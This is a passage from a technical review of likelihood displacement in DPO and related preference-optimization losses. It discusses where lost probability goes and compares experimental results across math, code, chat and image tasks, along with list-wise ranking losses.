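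The identity predicts this, but so does the squeezing effect, because squeezing gets worse after long SFT. SFT also can't be the only cause, since the preferred token's probability fell without it in Razin and colleagues' single-token experiments.

Tajwar and colleagues saw the preferred response's probability rise in one run, which fits this argument. Their Mistral model had gone through SFT on answers from a different dataset, so its reference model had no particular reason to resemble the preferred responses. They, however, attribute the rise to greater differences between the two responses in each pair.

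A small simulation sampled both responses from the reference model and varied only the number of prompts. The preferred responses became more likely with few prompts and less likely with many. The identity allows both results, so some other factor must determine which one occurs.

### Many good answers

The second argument doesn't depend on SFT. Suppose a prompt has 100 good replies, each with a probability of 0.005, and bad replies share the remaining half. Five of the good replies appear in the training data as preferred responses. Training might have this effect:

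| | Five labelled good replies | 95 other good replies | All bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.005 each | 0.005 each | 0.5 in total |
| After | 0.004 each | about 0.0093 each | 0.1 in total |

The log-probability of every labelled reply has fallen by 0.22 nats, which counts as likelihood displacement, but the chance of a good reply has risen from 50% to 90%. Real prompts have far more than 100 acceptable replies if you count each wording separately, so a much larger fall could be just as harmless.

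For this to happen, the other good replies have to gain probability, although no training pair contains them. They can, because a model generalizes from the responses it is trained on. When "Yes" became less likely in Razin and colleagues' experiments, variants such as lowercase "yes" gained probability, although they were not in the training pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO can't promote good responses that are missing from the data, because its loss has no explicit signal to raise them. That would be true if the model stored each response separately, but real models don't.

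The evidence on longer responses is less encouraging, since even paraphrases of the preferred response became less likely in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. But those experiments tracked only a few of the possible texts. Even if a hundred paraphrases became less likely, thousands of other good answers could become more likely. To find out whether the model gives good answers more often, one has to sample its answers and judge them.

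### A moderate fall goes with the best results

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a dataset of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two similar losses, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the probability of unseen preferred summaries fell, the win rate first rose and then declined. Some runs with a small $\beta$, which only weakly penalizes drift from the starting model, did best after only a quarter of the data.

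They concluded that the fall is not necessarily a problem and is "even necessary for improvement". The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful because all three losses depend only on the margin, and in most runs with almost no fall, the model had hardly changed. The comparison did not include a loss that improved the model while keeping the probability of the preferred summaries high.

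A toy experiment in the same paper gives a reason for caution. A small network learned to choose a path through a tree, with three options at each step. It was first fine-tuned on one path with SFT and then learned to prefer that path to another. Both paths lost probability, and paths that appeared nowhere in the data gained a substantial share, though nothing in the training indicated that they were good.

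Shi, Land and colleagues at the AI company Cohere studied the question on larger models in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained versions of Cohere's Command R with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using two datasets: UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and an in-house collection of over 100,000. They tested DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with six settings, and measured the average log-probability per token on unseen pairs. To judge quality, they used a reward model to score the models' answers to 433 prompts against those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other competitors.

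The best models gave preferred responses a middling probability. A curve with a single bend fitted the relation between that probability and the chance of winning about 25% more closely than a straight line did. That is a sizeable improvement, even though a curve with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight line. Larger margins didn't reliably help either, and under DPO and IPO very large margins were associated with worse results after about 1,000 steps. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar finding by Zhang and Ranganath that a lower DPO loss doesn't necessarily bring a higher win rate. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between length and the probability of preferred responses.

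Adding an SFT term to DPO helped only to the extent that it moved the probability of preferred responses into a better range, and too much of it could hurt. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) later reported a result consistent with this. It tested five weights for such a term, from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.03 scored best on AlpacaEval 2. At the start of training, the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss with a weight of 0.5, and so roughly 6% as large with a weight of 0.03.

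These comparisons are between runs with different settings, and a setting such as $\beta$ changes much more than the probability of the preferred response. The 7B model, judge and prompts are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment exactly.

### Two warning signs

If some fall is good and too much is bad, a developer needs to know when to stop training. Shi and colleagues propose monitoring the ten most likely tokens at each position. The first measure is their entropy, which is high when the ten are about equally likely and low when one is much more likely than the rest.

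If a position has only two plausible tokens, and the preferred one has a probability of 0.9 and its rival 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. As the preferred token's probability falls to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit. If that probability falls further, to 0.1, the entropy returns to 0.47 bits because the rival now dominates. So when preferred responses are becoming less likely, rising entropy suggests that the model is spreading probability across more tokens, and a later drop in entropy suggests that other tokens have become dominant. Under DPO and IPO, entropy often began to drop at about the same time as the chance of winning peaked.

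Entropy also drops when a model becomes more certain of the preferred token, so it has to be read together with the preferred curve. The other warning sign, which appeared with the hinge loss, is a decline in the total probability of the top ten tokens. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and may, for example, switch languages in the middle of an answer.

### Does the fall make answers more varied?

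Shi and colleagues think a moderate fall helps because it makes a model's output more diverse. Within each method, models that assigned lower probability to the preferred responses used a wider variety of word sequences across their answers. But diversity kept increasing after quality had begun to decline, so it can't fully explain the improvement.

Other work finds that preference tuning makes models' outputs less diverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats this as established and mentions a possible cause in the data, that annotators tend to favour the more conventional of two equally correct answers. *TokenRatio* (2026) measured diversity on 100 UltraFeedback prompts, with mixed results. The SFT model was less certain of its next token than models trained with DPO-style methods, and its samples overlapped less with one another, but it used a narrower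 range of words.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Shi and colleagues compared preference-tuned models with each other, while the other studies compared them with SFT models. Shi and colleagues also counted word sequences across answers to different prompts, whereas the argument from many good answers is about probability spreading over different answers to the same prompt. The overlap between samples in *TokenRatio* is closer to a measure of that spread, and it suggests that DPO often concentrates probability instead. A model can still improve by concentrating probability on good answers, but greater variety would not explain that improvement.

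### When the model already writes better answers

A preferred response is better than the one it was paired with, but it may be worse than what the model already writes. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the preferred response deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. Making the preferred response more likely would make this model worse. They estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback.

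They tested this with two losses that set the direction of the change on purpose:

$$\text{raising: }-\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y^+)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y^-)\big)\qquad\text{lowering: }\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y^+)\big)-\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y^+)-\beta\Delta(y^-)\big)$$

The first loss pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The second pushes both down, but the rejected one further. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on four kinds of response pairs for the same 32,000 prompts. In one kind, a stronger model wrote the preferred response from scratch, and plain SFT on those responses worked better than any of the preference losses. For the other three kinds, the table shows the average change, in percentage points, on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers.

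| Source of the preferred response | Raising loss | DPO | Lowering loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | −2.0 / +1.3 | −0.7 / +2.9 | +0.6 / +3.5 |
| The model itself | 0.0 / +2.2 | +0.6 / +2.7 | +1.6 / +3.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the model's answer | +2.9 / +4.4 | −1.7 / +2.8 | −5.2 / −3.6 |

When the preferred responses came mostly from weaker models, the loss that lowered their probability did best. When they were GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, the same loss did about 8 points worse than the loss that raised their probability. This is better evidence than a comparison of training curves, because the researchers controlled whether the probability rose or fell. The evidence is stronger for the harm than for the benefit, because the lowering loss beat DPO in the first row by only about as much as checkpoints of a single run usually vary.

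The quality of the preferred responses may also help explain the results at Cohere. Shi and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback too, and if Command R could already write better answers than many of the preferred responses in the dataset, some fall in the probability of those responses would be an improvement.

### When few answers are acceptable

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues noted a drawback of their argument. If DPO makes all the responses in the data less likely, it makes responses the model has extrapolated more likely, and the identity doesn't guarantee that these are good. In the earlier example with outcomes A and B, the average change over reference samples is −0.44 nats in A and −2.45 in B. Both have to be negative, but only A is a good result.

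How much a fall in the preferred response's probability matters depends on the share of other responses that are acceptable. If a prompt has 100 good replies, the labelled ones can become less likely while the total probability of good replies rises. If it has only one, any probability that reply loses goes to bad replies. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which the preferred response has a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0 and a third response 0.8. The DPO loss is zero, but if the responses are computer programs and the third has a bug, the model fails four times out of five. Mathematics problems and requests that a model should refuse raise the same difficulty.

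Even a single correct answer can have many wordings. TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, includes one about who succeeded Arthur Balfour as British prime minister and lists six versions of Henry Campbell-Bannerman's name as correct. Probability can move between those versions without harm, but moving it to another person's name makes a wrong answer more likely.

Shi and colleagues found that models did better on TriviaQA and a similar test the more probability they gave to the preferred responses in UltraFeedback. The trend was the same when GPT-4o graded the answers for meaning, so wording alone doesn't explain it. However, they measured the probability of UltraFeedback responses, not of the trivia answers. The models whose probabilities fell least may have changed less in training and so forgotten fewer facts.

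## Where the lost probability goes and what damage it does

A fall in the probability of preferred responses is a problem if the lost probability goes to worse responses, and otherwise a side effect of learning.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes the common worry that the lost probability goes to responses outside the training data (out-of-distribution responses). This shift does not necessarily make the model worse, because nearly all good responses are outside the training data too.

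### What the DPO loss permits

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that first fits a reward model. Xu, Fu and colleagues proved that every model PPO could reach by maximizing its objective also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some models that minimize the DPO loss are ones PPO could not reach this way.

Their counterexample resembles the earlier one about computer programs. The DPO loss is at its minimum when the trained model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1, the rejected one 0 and a third response 0.9. Here, though, the reference model would never produce the third response. PPO rules out this trained model because its penalty for drifting from the reference model covers everything the trained model writes, and is infinite for a response the reference model would never produce.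 The DPO loss uses the reference model's probabilities only for the two responses in the pair.

The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but training may never reach them. To test whether it does, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on 8 prompts with 8 possible responses each, using data that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of some uncovered responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model for PPO also overrated uncovered responses, but the penalty kept PPO from moving towards them.

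### A rise, then a fall

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three things that happen as DPO training goes on: a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation into merely suppressing them, and a dispersion of probability onto unseen responses. Their explanation starts from how steeply the loss depends on each of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi^-}\Big/\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

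If the preferred response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the gradient on the rejected probability is 100 times as large as the gradient on the preferred one. This ratio grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, which suggests that training then does little except lower that probability further.

This step is weaker than it looks, because the loss is equally sensitive to the two log-probabilities, in opposite directions, however rare the rejected response becomes. The factor of 100 appears only because the same relative change is a much smaller absolute change for a rarer response. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that, for individual tokens, the gradients from the two responses are on the same scale. They also argue that reward models avoid the problem because the gradients on the two rewards balance, but DPO's gradients on its two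 implicit rewards balance in the same way. Reward models differ because their scores, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to one.

In their toy experiment, a small network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Two of the ten never appeared in the training data, and the other eight began with a probability of 0.12 each. The preferred responses became more likely at first, then less likely, while the two unseen responses gained probability. When the preferred and rejected responses both started out likely, as with on-policy data, the best response peaked at about 0.6 and the unseen ones gained very little. The network trained on the same few examples up to 2,000 times, which the group says exaggerates the effect.

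Gradient entanglement better explains the turning point. While training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Jian, Yang and colleagues (*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, 2025) tracked the squared length of the preferred response's gradient minus the inner product of the preferred and rejected responses' gradients. This difference started positive and later turned negative, and the preferred response's log-probability rose and then fell, as the formula predicts. But in the tweet experiment, the formula's threshold hadn't predicted the fall.

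### Which responses gain in language models

*Gradient-Gated DPO* provides the most direct measurements, tracking several kinds of response on held-out prompts. Its main run trained Pythia-410M, a small model, for five or six passes over a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.9 nats, that of rejected responses by 26.4, and that of unrelated responses by 27.6. Only the model's most likely output gained, by 5.9 nats. This is the squeezing effect again, with probability concentrating on the most likely output rather than scattering at random over unseen text.

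With the IPO loss, the preferred responses lost only 1 nat of log-probability, but the unrelated ones still lost 8. A nearly flat curve for preferred responses therefore doesn't rule out large changes in the probability of other responses.

The size of the fall also depends heavily on the model. On the same dataset, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 6.2 nats in Qwen1.5-7B and by 0.06 nats in LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.1 nats in LLaMA-7B.

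Jian and colleagues prove that when the preferred response becomes less likely, most of the lost probability goes to the response that was already most likely. This result can't apply when the preferred response was itself the most likely, as in many of Razin and colleagues' single-token runs.

Jian and colleagues also ran a small test with the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers from the same Qwen model and trained it to prefer five correct ones to five incorrect ones, leaving its most likely answer out of the data. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted answer also became more likely. So probability can move to the model's most likely answer even when there is no displacement. This does harm if that answer is wrong, but Jian and colleagues don't say whether it was.

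### Mathematics

Chen and colleagues cite four groups, including Pal's, that found DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Chen's group attributes this to the small number of right answers.

Pang and colleagues report results on three tasks: GSM8K (grade-school math problems), MATH (competition problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). They used Llama 2 70B to generate 20 or 30 solutions to each training question, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly after one round of training. The likelihood term in the last row is an SFT term on the preferred solutions.

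| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Running DPO after SFT lowered the model's score by 4.9 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on MATH, where it ended up below the untrained model (compare the second and fourth rows). Its ARC score rose by 3.7 points.

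The log-probability curves for preferred solutions don't match these results very well. Under plain DPO, the log-probability of preferred solutions fell on GSM8K, yet accuracy was 6.2 points higher than before training. The log-probability barely rose on both MATH and ARC, but accuracy was unchanged on one and improved by 5 points on the other. The large gains with the likelihood term seem to support the view that the drop in log-probability causes the harm, but the term also gives the model extra training on correct answers. On MATH, SFT alone came within a point of DPO with the likelihood term.

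A result from Yan and colleagues is even harder to reconcile with a simple account of harm. They trained two Baichuan2 models on about 5,800 pairs of solutions to MATH problems and varied the sources of the preferred and rejected solutions. For the on-policy solutions, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight from the 33-billion-parameter model. The off-policy preferred solutions came from the dataset itself, and the rejected ones came from a weaker Qwen model. In the table, changes are in nats per token, and "full marks" is the percentage of answers to two sets of test problems that GPT-4 gave the top score.

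| Preferred / rejected | 13B: preferred | 13B: rejected | 13B: full marks | 33B: preferred | 33B: rejected | 33B: full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 32.2 | | | 44.5 |
| On-policy / on-policy | −0.050 | −0.059 | 37.1 | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5 |
| Dataset / on-policy | +0.051 | −0.306 | 32.9 | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2 |
| On-policy / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 28.3 | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5 |
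| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 26.8 | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6 |

In both models, the preferred solutions became less likely only with fully on-policy pairs, and those pairs gave the best results. Even the smaller model's fall of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token solution. The worst result, a drop of 5.4 points, came in a run where the preferred solutions became more likely.

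The group's explanation is that a slow decline in the probability of the rejected responses protects the model. That fits the on-policy runs but not the others. In the 13B model, the probability of the rejected solutions fell much further in the second kind of run than in the fourth, yet the second scored 6 points higher. The source of the data changes a lot besides the probabilities, such as the style of solution the model learns from, so the experiment can't show that the fall is good. But it does show that performance in mathematics can suffer without a fall in the probability of the preferred solutions.

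### Programming and chat

Xu and colleagues found the most complete failure when they trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama for competitive programming. They used correct programs from the CodeContests dataset as preferred responses and incorrect ones as rejected responses. For each test problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten of those that passed the public examples. It solved 15.2% of problems after SFT but none after one pass of DPO, when much of its output was meaningless code. The model trained with PPO, which used the test cases as its reward, solved 22.4%.

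Off-policy data can't be the whole cause. When the researchers repeatedly sampled new programs from the model, labelled them with the test cases and ran DPO on them, the model solved 3.2% of the problems, still far fewer than after SFT. But they didn't measure the log-probability of the correct programs, so displacement is only a plausible explanation here. PPO can also make a model much worse at code. On the introductory problems of another benchmark, APPS, a basic version of PPO cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Raising it to 44.4% took a larger batch and two other changes.

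The same paper reports clear gains from DPO in chat. On prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's reply to the SFT model's in 53% of comparisons and the SFT model's in 16%. DPO's replies also beat the preferred responses in the dataset, by 55% to 24%. PPO did somewhat better than DPO, but DPO did not collapse as it did on code.

Safety training gave intermediate results. A Llama 2 model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time after SFT on a general dataset, and 55.4% after DPO. Running SFT on safe responses from the preference data before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Also dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and dropping pairs in which both were safe as well raised it to 95.8% but made the answers much less helpful. Pairs whose responses didn't differ in safety limited the improvement, much as pairs of two refusals did in Razin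 and colleagues' experiment.

The number of acceptable answers explains part of the contrast between code and chat. The measurements of squeezing suggest that how good the model already is also matters. If DPO makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, it should help where that answer is usually right and hurt where it is usually wrong. In the results from Pang and colleagues, DPO did worse on the benchmarks where the model started out less accurate. After SFT, the model was right on 80% of ARC questions, 65% of GSM8K and 17% of MATH, and DPO then changed its accuracy by +3.7, −4.9 and −6.3 points. Off-policy pairs also hurt the 13B Baichuan2 model more than the stronger 33B one. These are only a few cases, and they differ in other ways. ARC, for instance, is multiple-choice, so a model can reach the right letter by faulty reasoning.

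### Answers about images

Lost probability is a particular concern in models that take images as well as text. These models have learned from text what usually appears in a kitchen, for example, and may mention a kettle that isn't in the picture. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that DPO makes this worse. Both responses in a pair often name the same real objects, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also makes correct descriptions less likely, and the model relies more on what it learned from text.

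Two InternVL3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, were trained on 320,000 preference pairs. Under DPO, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose briefly, then declined from about step 1,000 and ended near +2, while the implicit reward of rejected responses ended at −25. The larger model's score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, dropped from 88.5 to 86.9.

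Their remedy multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward $r^-$ by a factor $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ACPO}}=-\ln\sigma(r^+-\alpha\,r^-),\qquad \alpha=\frac{r^+-0.1\,(n^++n^-)}{r^-}$$

Here $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the lengths of the two responses in tokens. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant at each step and keeps it between 0.3 and 0.95. Suppose the rewards are +10 and −25 and the responses have 300 tokens in total. The target margin is then 30. The actual margin is 35, which is above the target, so the push against the rejected response shrinks to 80% of its usual strength. With this loss, the preferred reward settled near +10 and the POPE score rose to 89.2.

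Huang and colleagues call the decline under DPO likelihood displacement, but it doesn't meet the usual definition. At their $\beta$ of 0.1, a final value of +2 means that the log-probability of the preferred responses was still about 20 nats higher than before training. The drop on POPE therefore happened even though the preferred responses had become more probable overall. DPO also improved the larger model's scores for following instructions (from 0.480 to 0.500) and for reading English text in images (from 0.456 to 0.479).

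The IPO results are another reason for doubt. IPO hardly changed the preferred reward in the plotted curves. The larger model kept its POPE score of 88.7, but the smaller model's score fell from 88.8 to 85.6, further than with DPO. The preference data are private, so outsiders can't check whether the pairs themselves encourage invented objects.

### Telling the fall apart from long training

Besides lowering the preferred probability, long training can have other effects on a model, such as overfitting. In the second pass over the MATH pairs, Yan and colleagues' DPO model separated preferred from rejected training solutions with 100% accuracy, while its accuracy on unseen pairs had almost stopped improving. If a model gets worse late in training, the cause might be overfitting rather than the accompanying fall in preferred probability.

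The clearest evidence on when the damage appears comes from *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, which trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's summaries of 512 unseen posts with the original model's. After one pass of DPO, the preferred summaries had mostly become less likely, but the trained model won 51.8% of comparisons, so the drop had done no visible harm. Its win rate fell to 45.0% after two passes and 34.7% after four. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found much the same pattern, as did the group at Cohere.

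The same experiments show why the effects of the drop in probability are hard to separate from those of longer training. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% became even less likely in each of the next three, so in a DPO run the drop nearly always grows as training continues.

Separating the effect of long training from the effect of making preferred responses less likely requires a loss that lowers their probability less over the same amount of training. The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, does this by raising $\beta$ for any response whose probability drops. If a preferred summary becomes a tenth as likely, its $\beta$ becomes ten times as large. Preferred summaries still lost probability, but much less than under DPO, and only 4.2% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling throughout. After four passes over the same data, the SquaredPO model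 won 51.0% of comparisons with the untrained model, compared with 34.7% for the DPO model.

Long training on these pairs was therefore not enough to ruin the SquaredPO model. But its win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% from the first pass to the last, so it hardly improved on the untrained model either. SquaredPO may have prevented damage by keeping the whole model close to its starting point, not just the probability of the preferred summaries. A fairer test would compare it with a DPO model that had moved equally far from the reference model, for instance one trained with a larger $\beta$ or stopped earlier.

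## Whether scoring lists or single responses fixes the level

DPO does not fix the level of the preferred response's probability because it compares only two responses. Researchers have tried to remedy this by comparing more responses at once, or by dropping the comparison and giving each response its own target. They have largely used existing losses from learning to rank.

### DPO for ranked lists

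In an appendix to the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues extended the method from pairs to lists of any length. They replaced the Bradley–Terry model with the Plackett–Luce model, which describes how a rater puts $K$ responses in order. The rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e$ raised to its reward. Write $s_i=\beta\Delta(y_i)$ for the implicit reward of a response and $s_{(k)}$ for that of the response in place $k$. The loss for one ranked list is then

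$$\mathcal L_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{e^{s_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_{(j)}}}$$

This is the ListMLE loss from web search, applied to implicit rewards. With two responses, it reduces to the DPO loss. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, as it does with pairs.

That cancellation also leaves the level open. A list of $K$ responses has $K$ implicit rewards, but the loss depends only on the $K-1$ gaps between them, so one number stays free whether $K$ is 2 or 200. Suppose the reference model gives three responses a probability of 0.2 each and everything else the remaining 0.4. Here are two possible results of training:

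| | Best | Middle | Worst | All others | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.792 |
| High level | 0.541 | 0.054 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 1.471 |
| Low level | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.911 | 1.471 |

Each response is ten times as likely as the next in both results, so the loss is the same. As with pairs, the comparisons would fix the level only if they covered every possible response, and lists of sampled responses fall far short of that. For example, if eight responses have a log-probability of −100 nats each, together they make up about 3 parts in 10⁴³ of the model's probability.

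A longer list doesn't remove the negative gradient. For any translation-invariant loss, the gradients with respect to the implicit rewards in a list sum to zero. An upward push on a good response is therefore matched by an equal total downward push on others, and a longer list only spreads that downward push over more responses.

### What longer lists gain

Training on lists can still produce better models, because lists contain more information about quality than pairs do. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared seven ranking losses. They ran SFT on a 770-million-parameter T5 model, sampled eight responses per prompt from it, and used a larger reward model to compare every pair. Each response's label $\psi_i$ is its average probability of beating the responses in its list.

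The Plackett–Luce loss uses only the order of the labels. It treats a list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like one with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, where the order is nearly arbitrary. The loss that Liu and colleagues recommend, LiPO-λ, keeps DPO's pairwise terms but gives each pair a weight:

$$\mathcal L_{\lambda}=-\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}w_{ij}\ln\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad w_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\ln(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\ln(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

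Here $\tau_i$ is the rank of response $i$ under the model's current scores. The weight is how much the ranking metric DCG (unnormalized NDCG) would change if the two responses swapped places. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that differ clearly in quality and include a response near the top of the list.

The table shows how often a judge model, PaLM 2, preferred the trained model's response to the SFT target response.

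| Loss | Reddit summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, squared error | 39.9 | 22.0 |
| Pointwise, logistic | 49.3 | 25.7 |
| Softmax | 58.6 | 28.9 |
| Pairwise hinge | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett–Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 |

The Plackett–Luce loss did no better than DPO trained on all the pairs from the same lists. LiPO-λ did better than both, although its lead on summaries was within the margin of error. Human raters saw a larger difference on summaries, choosing the LiPO-λ summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett–Luce. In dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. With an 11-billion-parameter model, LiPO-λ led DPO by only 1.0 to 1.4 points according to the judge model.

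LiPO-λ doesn't fix the level, because adding a constant to all the scores changes neither the differences between them nor the order that sets the weights. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (2024) and *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) train on NDCG itself and report gains over earlier losses, but NDCG doesn't depend on the level either.

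### A list loss with its anchor removed

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a list loss before LiPO. The loss has the Plackett–Luce form, but the score of a response is its average log-probability per token, with no reference model. The published method also anchors this loss with an SFT term on the best response, added to keep the text fluent. For a list of $K$ responses, the term's weight is $0.05(K-1)^2$, so it grows from 0.05 for a pair to 0.8 for a list of five.

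Researchers trained LLaMA-7B on human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. With the original pairs, a separate reward model gave responses from their method an average of 55.4 out of 100, compared with 52.8 for DPO and 48.8 for SFT. Adding a third response from ChatGPT raised the scores to 68.0 for their method and 64.1 for DPO. When the third response came from Alpaca-7B, a weaker model, DPO scored slightly higher, at 59.3 against 58.7. The quality of the added response evidently mattered more than the length of the list.

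Song and colleagues then removed parts of the loss, including a "temperature" that scales each score according to how far apart the reward model rates the responses. The first number in each cell is BLEU, which measures the output's overlap with a reference text, and the second is the reward score.

| Training | Pairs | Three responses (Alpaca) | Three responses (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.5 / 55.4 | 22.1 / 58.7 | 23.1 / 68.0 |
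| No SFT term | 9.9 / 53.3 | 18.3 / 59.7 | 21.8 / 67.8 |
| No SFT term, no temperature | 5.1 / 46.2 | 2.1 / 32.3 | 6.3 / 43.2 |

With the plain list loss (last row), text quality collapsed with three responses, as it did with two. With the Alpaca lists, the model ended up worse than the original LLaMA-7B, which had a BLEU of 13.1 and a reward score of 38.9.

The middle row looks like an exception, since the models trained on three responses did nearly as well without the SFT term. Song and colleagues suggest that the temperature stops training from penalizing responses that are almost as good as the best one. The formula points to another possible reason. Let $g_2$ and $g_3$ be the gaps in rating between the best response and the second and third, with $g_3$ the larger. The part of the loss for picking the best response is

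$$\ln\big(1+e^{\,g_2s_2-g_3s_1}+e^{\,g_3s_3-g_3s_1}\big)$$

Adding a constant $c$ to all three scores multiplies the middle term by $e^{-(g_3-g_2)c}$, so the loss falls when all three responses become more likely. With only two responses, both scores have the same multiplier and the constant cancels. The temperature happens to raise the level in lists of three but not in pairs, and the BLEU scores follow the same pattern. The BLEU scores are indirect evidence because they measure the text and not its log-probability.

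### Two losses that differ in the anchor

A more direct test comes from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. They derived two losses for the same kind of data, a prompt with $K$ responses that each have a numerical rating $\rho_i$. Both losses begin by turning the ratings into shares that add up to one:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\rho_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\alpha}}$$

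A small $\alpha$ gives nearly the whole share to the best response. The two losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_i\Big[q_i\ln\sigma(s_i)+\frac1K\ln\sigma(-s_i)\Big]$$

InfoNCA is ListNet's softmax loss with the shares as grades. It trains the model to identify which of the $K$ responses came from an ideal model, given that the rest came from the starting model. NCA looks at one response at a time and trains the model to tell which of the two models wrote it. When $K$ is 2 and $\alpha$ approaches zero, InfoNCA becomes DPO, and NCA becomes

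$$-\ln\sigma(s^+)-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(-s^+)-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(-s^-)$$

If the scores can move independently, setting the derivatives to zero shows how the two losses differ:

$$\text{InfoNCA: } s_i=\ln q_i+\text{constant}\qquad\qquad\text{NCA: } s_i=\ln q_i+\ln K$$

NCA replaces the free constant with $\ln K$, so four responses with shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 have targets of 0.88, −0.22, −0.92 and −0.92. A response with an above-average share should therefore become more likely than under the reference model, and one with a below-average share less likely. A softmax loss with a virtual candidate of grade $1/K$ would have the same minimum.

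Chen and colleagues trained models on lists of four rated responses and on pairs. The preferred response became less likely under InfoNCA and DPO, which have no anchor, and more likely under NCA, which has one. The pattern was the same for lists and pairs, so the direction of the change depended on the anchor and not on the number of responses.

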